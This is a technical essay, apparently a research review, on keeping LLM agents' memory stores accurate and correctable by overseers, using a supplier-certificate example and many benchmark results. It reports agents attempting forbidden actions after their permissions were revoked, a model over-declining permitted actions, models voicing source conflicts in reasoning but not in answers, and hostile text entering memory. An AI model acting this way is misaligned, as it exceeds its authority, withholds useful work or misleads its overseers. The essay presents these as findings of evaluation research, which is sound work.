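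The law settles some contradictions. If a regulator has the legal power to revoke a certificate, a genuine revocation notice makes the certificate invalid and isn't just evidence that it is. A registry that still lists the certificate as valid is out of date. The ranking should distinguish such acts from the regulator's ordinary reports, which can be mistaken.

There is a strong case for ranking an overseer's corrections above all other inputs. People build the store so that they can correct it, and a system that weighed each correction against its own evidence could refuse the ones that mattered most. The success postulate is therefore sensible for corrections, even if it is a poor fit for routine feeds. The same reasoning counts against shielded contraction, in which the system refuses to give up certain beliefs, unless the overseer can lift the protection.

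But an overseer can be wrong, or someone may have stolen her password. A purchasing manager with the right to make corrections might also enter one to avoid paying the tariff. It helps to separate what the system acts on from what the evidence supports. The correction can take effect immediately while the store keeps the regulator's notice, shows the conflict and records who overruled the notice. For costly or irreversible actions, the company could require a second person to confirm the correction.

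A correction should also not take priority forever. It has to outrank repeated copies of evidence that the overseer has already considered, because under last-write-wins the registry's next nightly copy would undo it. But suppose she enters a correction after the regulator admits that its notice was a mistake, and six months later the regulator revokes the certificate for a new reason. If her correction still took priority, the agent would go on claiming an exemption that she had never meant to defend. New evidence should reopen the question and return it to her.

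## Turning text into entries

So far the regulator's notice has reached the store as ¬a, but in practice a writer has to extract that sentence from a page of prose. Suppose the notice says that the regulator will revoke the certificate unless the supplier corrects its test records by 10 April, and the writer enters ¬a. Given that entry, the revision engine correctly gives up a, drops d, keeps q because of the audit, and records the notice as the reason. The store is consistent and has lost nothing it could have kept, but it is wrong because the notice only threatens revocation. If the registry confirms the next day that the certificate is valid, a system that ranks regulators above registries will reject the confirmation and keep the error.

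The revision postulates govern how the new beliefs depend on the old beliefs and the input, but not whether the input matches the text it came from. If the writer misread the regulator's text, an assumption-based label could mark the certificate as invalid on the assumption that the regulator is right, even though the regulator never said so. The company could treat the writer as fallible, as it does the admission check, by adding a separate assumption for each version of the writer that it reads documents correctly.

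*TASK Memory* (2026) cites a benchmark, HaluMem, as evidence that memory systems introduce false statements when they extract and update entries. *Memory Is a Derivation* applied its audit method, DerivAudit, to 400 unedited entries that two memory systems had written from long conversations in LoCoMo and HaluMem. Two language models independently judged whether the conversation up to that point supported everything in each entry, and a third settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of a sample of the labels. Of the 391 entries with a clear verdict, 78, or about one in five, went beyond what the conversation supported. One stated that a woman was building a sports academy, when she only hoped to found one.

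### Choosing and splitting claims

The writer first has to decide what deserves an entry. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that general extraction by a language model lowered accuracy by 60 points in one domain, while hand-tuned extraction rules missed facts outside the domain they suited. An omission leaves an overseer no entry to inspect and can hide a dispute between sources. According to *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a conflict in the source material may be fully, partly or not at all visible in the store after extraction. A method for choosing between validated inputs can't help if only one of them has an entry.

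The writer then splits the text into claims. Revision works best with one sourced statement per entry, but splitting can remove the connections between statements. If the writer records "the regulator will revoke the certificate" and "the supplier has until 10 April to correct its records" as separate entries, they lose the "unless" that made revocation depend on whether the supplier corrects its records. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) argues more generally that fixed ways of splitting claims do not adapt to context and let errors accumulate.

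Checking an entry's claims one by one misses most unsupported relations between them. DerivAudit tested this on 512 constructed entries, some of which joined facts by a relation that the evidence did not support. When the verifying models judged each entry as a whole, Qwen detected 61 percent of the unsupported relations, Gemma 94 percent and Llama 59 percent. When they judged the claims one by one, Qwen detected 16 percent and the other two detected none.

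A short proof in the same paper shows why a better verifier would not help. If two entries differ only in a relation, such as "because" or "unless", and splitting deletes that relation, the verifier receives the same input for both and has to give them the same score. The writer should therefore record the relation as a separate entry. In this example, that entry is a rule that the certificate becomes invalid on 10 April if the supplier has not corrected its records.

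### Names, dates and hedges

A claim also has to make sense without its document. *DecMetrics* (2025) calls this step decontextualization, which includes working out what words like "the company" refer to. A mistake here attaches a true statement to the wrong thing. In one DerivAudit case, a man said he was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. In the entry, he had been learning the violin for about four months. The passages the writer cited seemed to support this, and the error was clear only from the wider conversation. A store covering 500 suppliers, some with similar names, would offer many chances for such mistakes.

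*GroupMemBench* tests memory in conversations among several people. The strongest system answered 46.0 percent of all questions correctly, but only 37.7 percent of those involving ambiguous terms. These scores also reflect errors in finding entries and answering from them, so they only roughly measure how hard it is to resolve ambiguous terms.

Hedges are easy to lose because they look like padding. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to reword sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Averaged over four tasks, the models changed the expressed certainty in 30 to 49 percent of cases, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. On the radiology sentences, one Claude model had raised the certainty in 20 percent of cases after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced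 the problem but did not remove it. The measurements are somewhat imprecise because people agreed only weakly on which of two texts sounded more certain, though the language model used as judge matched their consensus better than the average individual did.

Altered meaning is a particular danger for stores that periodically rewrite their own entries. DerivAudit followed entries through repeated rewriting. With Gemma as the writer, the share of entries with altered timing rose from 8 percent at extraction to 70 percent by the fourth round. The share that changed whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 16 to 78 percent. Other conditions varied between the rounds, so rewriting may not account for all of the increase. Still, a system that has to reword an entry should go back to the original document each time.

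In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested the simple remedy of writing the source and certainty in labelled fields instead of a bracketed aside. A model compressed eight notes into 25 words or fewer, and a second pass checked whether the result still presented the claim as uncertain.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge survives in labelled fields | 30% | 56% |
| Hedge survives in a bracketed aside | 14% | 41% |

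Kwon published the prediction before testing Haiku on 60 new claims, and got almost the same difference. Making the aside longer did not help. Labels therefore seem worth using, although the evidence comes from one author and two models from the same company. Even with labels, many hedges disappeared under this much compression. The labels worked worst when sources disagreed. In one example, sales staff said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship and the account plan listed Berlin, but the record had only one field for the source. A belief store that gives each report its own entry should avoid this problem.

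*FACTWASH* (2026) points out that a factuality metric counts an entry that has lost its hedge as correct, because the claim itself matches the source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents based on five models followed confident wording in memory whatever its source, and concludes that the problem should be fixed when entries are recorded. It also found that agents ignored a passive warning tag, so a label may have no effect on the reader even if it survives compression.

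### Recording the reasons

A justification is only as good as the writer's account of where a claim came from. For each entry, DerivAudit compared the passages the writer had cited with a wider set that also included up to 12 passages from earlier in the conversation.

| | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Citations alone do not support the entry | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of these that the wider history supports | 60.0% | 59.8% |

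So most of the entries that looked unsupported were sound but badly cited. An overseer who checked entries only against their citations would reject many good ones. Incomplete citations also let an entry stay in the store after a document it depended on is gone, as with the unrecorded trade agreement.

Logging every document in the writer's prompt would not solve this. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced a conclusion from what supports it, since a false entry can cause an action while supporting nothing. The links matter most for conclusions that the writer saves as separate entries. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that, in seven of eight test settings, saving an intermediate conclusion did clearly more harm if a later correction invalidated it.

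In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) propose typed provenance, which gives each entry a role based on how the system obtained it. Their rules cover statements about the agent, its user and their relationships, but the roles would also suit a supplier store.

| Group | Roles | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | The regulator's notice says that the certificate is invalid |
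| Derived | Deterministic derivation, memory interpretation, recorded belief | The exemption applies, because the certificate is valid |
| Unverified | Model prior, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | A certificate covers all of a company's sites |

An entry that depends on anything unverified can never take a grounded role. So the agent's assumption about the supplier's new factory could not turn into something the registry had reported, however often the agent summarised it. Two entries count as independent only if they trace back to entirely different sources. Before the agent makes a statement, a program checks that current, adequately supported entries back it and that the recipient may see them.

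He and Yu tested the program on 24 cases they wrote. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule that checked only source tags let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. This shows that the program follows its rules and that source tags alone are too weak. However, the claims in these cases are already structured, so no model has to extract them from text. He and Yu also prove that every statement the program releases meets the policy, but the proof assumes the system has extracted every claim and assigned it the correct type. If the writer labels its own guess as an attributed report, the program treats it as one. He and Yu stress that even a supported entry can be false. Hostile text can also enter memory and later pass for part of the agent's own history.

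### What an admission check catches

The obvious safeguard is to have a second model check each proposed entry against the conversation. DerivAudit tested this with three open models on the 391 labelled entries. Each cell gives the share of unsupported entries that the check accepted, then the share of supported entries that it accepted.

| What the verifier received | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
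| The writer's citations | 85% / 90% | 67% / 84% | 83% / 95% |
| Citations and wider history | 81% / 90% | 77% / 97% | 90% / 97% |
| The same, plus a list of what the entry asserts | 77% / 91% | 59% / 94% | 88% / 97% |

Checking against the wider history allowed sound entries with poor citations to be accepted, but even the strictest combination admitted 59 percent of the unsupported entries. That check would have reduced the share of unsupported entries in the store from 20 to about 14 percent, but it would also have rejected 19 sound entries. Stronger verifiers might do better.

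Plausible fragments seem to mislead the verifiers. Qwen rejected only 9 percent of entries that combined facts scattered through the conversation into an unsupported claim. In a related test, it accepted 88 percent of unsupported entries, but only 10 percent when irrelevant passages replaced the plausible ones. Asking for more thorough checking can also make verifiers reject sound entries. When they had to confirm four additional true statements, Gemma's acceptance of sound entries fell from 93 to 3 percent and Llama's from 97 to 35 percent.

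Replacing a correct entry with a distorted one raised the failure rate on affected questions by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a correct entry raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 points on questions that needed that entry. A company should therefore send doubtful entries about certificates to a person instead of letting the verifier discard them.

### New text that undercuts an old entry

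Suppose the supplier announces that it has closed the factory named on its certificate. The announcement does not mention the certificate, and the store has no rule that a certificate lapses when its factory closes. Given only what is in the store, the news is compatible with a, so AGM's Vacuity postulate requires the system to keep a. A person or another program has to supply the connection between the closure and the certificate before the revision engine can drop a.

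*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases, which it calls implicit conflicts. Language models generated its 400 scenarios, and experts reviewed them. The scenarios are set inside conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In half of the scenarios, the new remark concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the effect is indirect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The table gives scores for same-attribute conflicts first, then for indirect ones.

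| Probe | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% / 69% | 91% / 89% |
| Premise resistance | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% / 14% | 78% / 75% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% / 55% | 32% / 43% |
| Overall | | 55.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any model without a memory system. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent, and four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10 percent. The fifth, LightMem, scored 17.8 percent, and Chao and colleagues attributed some of its errors to the writing step. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry 60.5 percent of the time, but flagged only 3.3 percent of those entries for an update. The outdated entries stayed in the store, where later searches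 could return them. *StaleBench* (2026) studies this failure separately.

CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, does this work when it writes to the store. It looks for entries that the new information might affect, including entries on other subjects. For each one, a language model either keeps it, marks it stale, replaces it or marks its current value unknown. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7 percent by itself and 68.0 percent with CUPMem. CUPMem remained weak on the third probe, which also depends on whether the model acts on the store's contents.

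Models have improved considerably since STALE appeared in May 2026, so 55.2 percent probably understates what current ones can do, although *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still cited it as the best model score in September. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later used the indirect conflicts in a different set-up, where an agent rejoins a team whose plans have changed. Its method checks the agent's old notes against what happened while the agent was away. In the main comparison, the method scored 88.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, against 70.3 for the next best method, and 52.3 against 30.0 with a Qwen model. Because the set-up differs, these scores can't be compared directly with the original ones. The method had no consistent advantage on another benchmark, where it is explicit what each update replaces. In a smaller test with Qwen, CUPMem beat it by 80.6 to 58.9 percent but used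 four times as many tokens.

Deciding which entries are out of date seems to be the hard part. *PACMI* (2026) describes a checker that caught all 100 questions with an outdated premise and raised no false alarms on 200 others, but the system had already sorted the checker's facts into current and outdated.

The right answer is not always clear. In one of STALE's examples, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives there, but the user might just be travelling. When evidence is this indirect, a belief store should mark the old entry as doubtful and record why, so that the purchasing agent can ask whether the certificate is still valid after the factory's closure before it claims the exemption again.

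## Whether the network follows the store

Suppose the writer has read the regulator's notice correctly and the revision engine has correctly updated the store, which now holds ¬a, no longer holds d and still supports q. The language model that answers questions and fills in forms may still behave as it did before the revision. Testers can check at three levels whether it follows the store.

| Level | What has to hold | In the supplier example |
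|---|---|---|
| Entries | Answers match the entries | The agent answers that the certificate is not valid |
| Consequences | Answers match what follows from the entries | The agent answers that the company may use the supplier and has no grounds for claiming the exemption |
| Actions | When an entry changes, the actions that depend on it change and the others do not | The agent stops claiming the exemption on customs forms but still orders brackets |

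A model can pass at one level and fail at another. A single correct action is also weak evidence that an agent follows the store. An agent that never claims exemptions would fill in this customs form correctly without consulting the store, so a tester has to change the entry and see whether the form changes too. None of the levels tests whether the store's entries are true, and an agent that follows the store perfectly will repeat any errors in the store.

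### Answers and entries

A model can follow an entry in the store only if that entry is retrieved for it. *StaleBench* tests retrieval with facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The store receives each version in turn, and the correct answer is the current one. For 53 percent of the 468 test facts, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first, because every version of a fact names the same subject.

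Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5 percent of the time, but this did not reliably help the models that read the results. A comparison of two stores shows why. For every question, both stores returned the same statement first, and it was correct 98.9 percent of the time. One store also returned older versions below it, while the other had overwritten them. The table gives the share of questions that two language models then answered correctly.

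| What the model received | qwen2.5:14b | glm-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Older versions included, no dates | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Older versions overwritten, no dates | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Older versions included, with years | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Older versions overwritten, with years | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without a store, the models answered only 8.8 and 24.4 percent correctly, so with one they were mostly relying on what they received. A belief store that keeps withdrawn entries for audit should therefore never pass those entries to the model without their dates or status.

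A model can miss a change even when the store has recorded it correctly. *StaleBench* also tested Graphiti, a memory system that keeps facts in a graph, on 150 facts. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks. It ranked the current version of a fact first for only 34.7 percent of questions, compared with 46 percent for a plain similarity search over a store with no marks. Ranking valid facts first raised this to 83.3 percent and raised the answering model's accuracy from 59.3 to 89.3 percent. An overseer who inspected the store would have found most of the marks in place, but no sign that the default search ignored them.

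Other systems record the status badly to begin with. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) compared the records of several memory systems with a reference list of what had changed. One system, FR-Bank, marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as stale when only about 102 were. After 72 percent of the changes, it still had an active entry with the old value. Retrieving only the newest record on each subject failed too, because in 26 test questions the agent needed to see that a plan had been cancelled, and this method never retrieved the cancelled plan.

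If the right entry reaches the model, it may conflict with the model's parametric knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and gave them a one-sentence document with a wrong answer to each question. In some runs the model saw the document straight away. In others it gave its own answer before seeing the document. A further test used 100 of these questions and included an instruction about which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

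| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

This is fairly good news for a belief store, since a model that accepts a false sentence about a film director will probably accept a true one about a certificate. The second column is more worrying, because a purchasing agent that told a buyer this morning that the certificate was valid has already given its own answer when the correction arrives. Once Claude had given its own answer, it still switched to the document 95.3 percent of the time for obscure subjects, but only 71.7 percent for famous ones. One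 supplier's certificate is very obscure, so the weights will seldom conflict with an entry about it. They are more likely to conflict with entries about general matters, such as what a certificate usually covers.

The experiment probably understates how strongly models resist a document that contradicts them. Without a document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct answer for the document to contradict. DeepSeek's low figure in the second column is also partly due to answers that supported neither side.

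The source a correction is attributed to also affects how much influence it has. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two sets of questions. In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, a statement attributed to a document had more influence than the same statement attributed to the user. An overseer's correction may therefore have more effect as a store entry than as a remark in the chat. But the models were poor at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct statement 78 to 90 percent of the time on average, and when their own answer was right, they kept it despite an incorrect statement only 31 to 41 percent of the time. All of these models have since been superseded.

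The wording of a statement affects how well it persuades a model, even when the content stays the same. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters false statements in 19 styles. Commands ("Remember that …"), formal language and appeals to authority persuaded the models more than hedged statements or reports of what somebody believes. A model should give less weight to a hedged entry, but it has no good reason to prefer a command to a plain statement.

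An overseer would also want the agent to report when an entry contradicts what it learned in training, because either could be wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). Every model could answer the test questions correctly by itself, but each question came with a document arguing for a wrong answer. On all but one question set, the models adopted the wrong answer more than half the time. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the answer that a user would see. In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, the models almost always flagged the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which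 a person reading the store is also most likely to miss.

### Answers and consequences

Many questions are about something that follows from the entries but is not itself an entry. The simplest way to get these wrong is to rely on an old conclusion that is still in the store. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* measured this with 462 questions asked after a correction. When the source fact was corrected but the outdated conclusion stayed in the store, 90.7 percent of answers were correct. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6 percent. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1 percent, so the extra text alone did not explain the errors. The equivalent in the supplier example is correcting the certificate entry but leaving a saved note that the exemption applies. An error rate of about one in eleven would be high for customs forms.

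Conclusions with more than one support, like q, are harder. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, who also has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate scores higher, so the answer should change.

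Before the withdrawal, the models were right every time. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1 percent of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 percent of those where it should stay the same. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing benchmarks: bAbI, which requires tracking a changing situation, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which require logical inference. Each cell in the last two columns gives accuracy for a direct answer, then for an answer after a short written chain of reasoning.

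| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models too often abandoned answers they should have kept. On bAbI, when answering directly, they too often kept answers they should have changed, so the models do not simply tend to change their answers. The low scores on FOLIO and ProofWriter also partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, which the models often got wrong before anything was withdrawn.

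Written reasoning helped most where the answer should stay the same, but many errors remained. Some of the reasoning shows how they arise. After the researchers withdrew a candidate's priority, some models excluded that candidate and compared only the other two, treating the loss of a reason for a conclusion as a reason against it. A purchasing agent making this mistake would stop using the supplier when the registry withdrew its listing, even though the audit was still enough reason to use it.

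The averages combine very different results from individual models. On direct answers to the priority task, Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer in 91.1 percent of cases, Gemma 3 12B in 75.2 percent and Qwen3-14B in only 17.1 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B did better than Qwen3-14B, at 29.2 percent.

Instructions made little difference. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Accuracy rose 8.6 points on the priority task but fell slightly on FOLIO. A general instruction to be accurate added 1.4 points. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) worked much better. It raised average accuracy in these cases by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task, and all five models reached at least 98.8 percent on the priority task. But a model trained only on the priority task gained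 just 2 to 6 points on the others, and Llama lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. The models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general ability to reconsider evidence, and Park and colleagues leave that question open.

These results matter most for designs that give the model raw entries and rely on it to work out the consequences. A justification network would already have labelled q as "in", so the model would only need to read the label. In the experiments, the model could also still see the withdrawn statement in the conversation, whereas a store can leave it out of the prompt.

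*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models against the AGM postulates in 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually satisfied Success and Consistency, meaning that they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting it. But they systematically violated the requirements of minimal change by adding beliefs that Inclusion forbids and failing to keep unrelated beliefs stable. The benchmark calls the second requirement Preservation. It is stricter than the eight AGM postulates, which allow full meet revision. An overseer therefore needs to check that a correction took effect and also ask about things it should not have changed.

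The models did worse when they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly. They kept information that the test had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained for reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but deteriorated faster over a sequence of revisions. Both are now old, and newer reasoning models may not share this weakness.

### Actions

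An agent can answer every question correctly and still act on an outdated belief. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests for this in a setting that closely resembles the supplier example. The model receives a list of premises, such as that a supplier's certification is current, and a list of prepared actions with the premises each one needs. Events then arrive, including corrections, revoked permissions and repairs. After each event, the model must assign every action one of eight options, such as proceed, verify, decline or withdraw. The dependencies are stated, so the model does not have to guess them, and a fixed program uses them to work out the correct choice.

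Abouzahra ran three small models on 350 scenarios with three versions of the prompt. Withdrawal recall, the share of newly blocked actions that the model withdrew, was never above 0.06. The table shows the results for one prompt and 150 of the scenarios, in which events blocked 372 actions.

| Model | Correct withdrawals (of 372) | Wrong withdrawals | Scenarios with a forbidden attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
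| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 | 21 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 1 | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 92.7% |

Recall counts only the option "withdraw". Qwen2.5-7B often chose to verify or decline instead, which also stops an action, so its recall makes it look more dangerous than it was. This caution also meant that it completed less useful work. Still, Llama and the smaller Qwen model attempted something forbidden in most scenarios, and adding a checklist to the prompt barely helped.

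Llama 3.1 8B was also tested in Park and colleagues' experiment, where it did well on the priority task both when the answer should stay the same and when it should change. In that task, someone withdrew one statement and immediately asked the question that depended on it. In Abouzahra's test, the model had to identify on its own which of several prepared actions had lost their support, and it never withdrew any. The comparison is rough because Abouzahra's task has more rules, a stricter output format and a limit on reply length, any of which could cause a small model to fail. Still, it suggests that asking an agent about its beliefs is a poor substitute for checking what it does.

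Fine-tuning raised the recall of Qwen2.5-3B to between 0.63 and 0.86, depending on the scenarios, but the model stopped reporting forged permissions, which it had caught in 114 of 150 cases before training. A version trained on simpler examples wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had another valid support, much like the models that dropped candidate B.

Agents also fail to use entries they have retrieved. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?*, the search returned the correct current value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval hardly changed this. *MemArbiter* (2026) calls the problem the "Memory-Action Gap" and distinguishes it from forgetting and from failed searches. Kumiho's answering model similarly invented answers despite having the right entry in its prompt.

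In other cases the agent acts on the wrong entry. *The Memory Trust Gap* gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, tasks such as booking a meeting room. When an outdated note was the only source, they acted on it 92 to 100 percent of the time. Their actions were consistent with the store but relied on outdated information, which shows why consistency alone is not enough. In a second set of tasks, the prompt also contained the current room from an authoritative calendar, and the three larger models ignored a plainly outdated note. But when a false date made the note look newer than the calendar, even by one day, the two largest models usually followed it. The 8-billion-parameter model did so in 94 to 100 percent of cases at the two strongest settings.

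*StaleBench* found that dates help, but they do so only if they mean what the model takes them to mean. If the store stamps the registry's nightly copy with the day it arrived, the old listing will look newer than the regulator's notice, and a model that reads dates well will be the most likely to follow the old listing.

An action can also be out of date because the agent planned it before the entry changed. Suppose the agent prepares a customs form on Monday and the store records the certificate's revocation on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the agent may answer a question about the certificate correctly and still submit the form. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) points out that refreshing an agent's memory does not refresh a decision already made from the old information. A tester who changes entries only before the agent starts work will miss this failure.

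### Whether newer models would do better

The evidence on consequences and actions comes almost entirely from small or superseded models. The tests of conflicts with parametric knowledge include stronger models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so their error rates are not estimates for the best models of late 2026.

The studies also don't show a simple trend with model size. When *The Memory Trust Gap* put the outdated and current values side by side in memory, with no other source, the two smaller models acted on the outdated value half the time and the two larger ones almost never did. But the larger models were easier to mislead with a false date. Du and colleagues found that larger models were less inclined to accept a statement that contradicted their training. That protects them against false entries, but could also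 make them slower to accept a true correction.

The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which Mullick and Tüzün tested. The models saw only a summary of the store, which gave the number of entries in each status and the names of the subjects that had changed. From this they judged whether the store held an outdated record relevant to a question, but they did not have to answer questions or take actions. When the summary named the relevant subjects in a short list, none of the three reliably beat a simple program that compared the question with the names. With a list of 60 names, the two GPT models did clearly better than the program, but Opus did not. Mullick and Tüzün conclude that what the store had recorded limited every model they tried.

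Stronger models will probably make fewer reasoning errors, such as dropping candidate B along with B's priority. But errors that arise before the model sees anything may persist. If the search software ignores an invalidation mark, as Graphiti's did, even a perfect reasoner may receive the old entry with no sign that it is out of date.

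## Ways to bind the network to the store

Better search and clearer dates make the purchasing agent more likely to read the right entry, but they don't change its weights. Researchers have tried to bind networks to stores more tightly by keeping facts out of the weights, rewriting the weights to match the store, training models to respect a set of rules, and checking a model's statements before anyone relies on them.

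### Keeping facts out of the weights

A model that never memorised a fact has no rival version of it to fall back on. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models on this principle, in a design that later work calls a limited memory language model. It has three steps:

1. Language models mark up the training text. GPT-4o added database lookups to 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these to mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each marked fact also becomes a database entry, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. The full database holds 54.6 million of these triples.
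2. The new model trains on the marked-up text, but the looked-up values do not count towards its loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
3. When the finished model produces a lookup, the surrounding software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value into the text. The model then continues from there.

The loss in the second step is

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t outside M

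Here xₜ is the token at position t, and M is the set of positions that hold looked-up values. Training therefore rewards the model for looking up Napoleon's birth date at the right moment, but not for memorizing it.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect with FactScore, the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model with 382 million parameters scored 14.0, and a limited memory model of the same size scored 31.9, close to the 34.0 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Switching off the database lowered the limited memory model's score to 12.8. It also lowered the model's score on T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, from 58.1 to 38.5 percent, well below the ordinary model's 52.0. The limited memory model therefore did depend on the database, but it still completed more than a third of the statements without it. Some of those may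 be good guesses from context, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

Their unlearning test comes closest to what an overseer needs. It used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. To make the model forget 5 percent of this material, the researchers deleted the matching database entries. A statistical test found no significant difference between the result and a model that had never seen the material, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. A leading method that changes the weights somewhat reduced the model's general ability. The statistical test does not show that nothing remains, but a deletion that takes effect without retraining is a large advantage.

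*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the triples with short passages of text, each linked to its source document. The database has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with other web text added. A model with 360 million parameters scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and 0.5 with the database off. An ordinary model of the same size and training data scored 1.3. With the database on, the model's score is level with GPT-4o-mini's and above Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although SimpleQA is meant to measure what models can answer without looking anything up.

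On PopQA, a test about obscure subjects, most of the model's errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and some came from not looking anything up. It rarely misused an entry it had received. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. This design therefore does well on the third condition for a belief store, that nothing overrides an entry, but less well on the second, that the reader receives the entry.

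Co-LMLM is also harder to audit in one respect, because it uses the network's internal state as the query. An overseer can read what the store returned but not what the query was for. Zhao and colleagues' model writes its query in words, so an overseer can see, for example, that it looked up Napoleon's birth date.

Both designs require training a model from scratch, so a company that rents a large commercial model can't adopt them. Nobody has yet shown that they work at the scale of large commercial models. They also deliberately leave general knowledge in the weights, because it applies in many contexts. The agent's assumption that a certificate covers all of a company's sites is this kind of knowledge, so it would probably stay in the weights, where an overseer can't read it.

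### Rewriting the weights to match the store

Model editing changes the weights of an existing network so that it gives a new answer. A company could in principle run an edit whenever the store changes. But Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* that deriving an encoding from readable records does not make the encoding readable. The overseer would be able to inspect the store, but could check the copy in the weights only by testing it.

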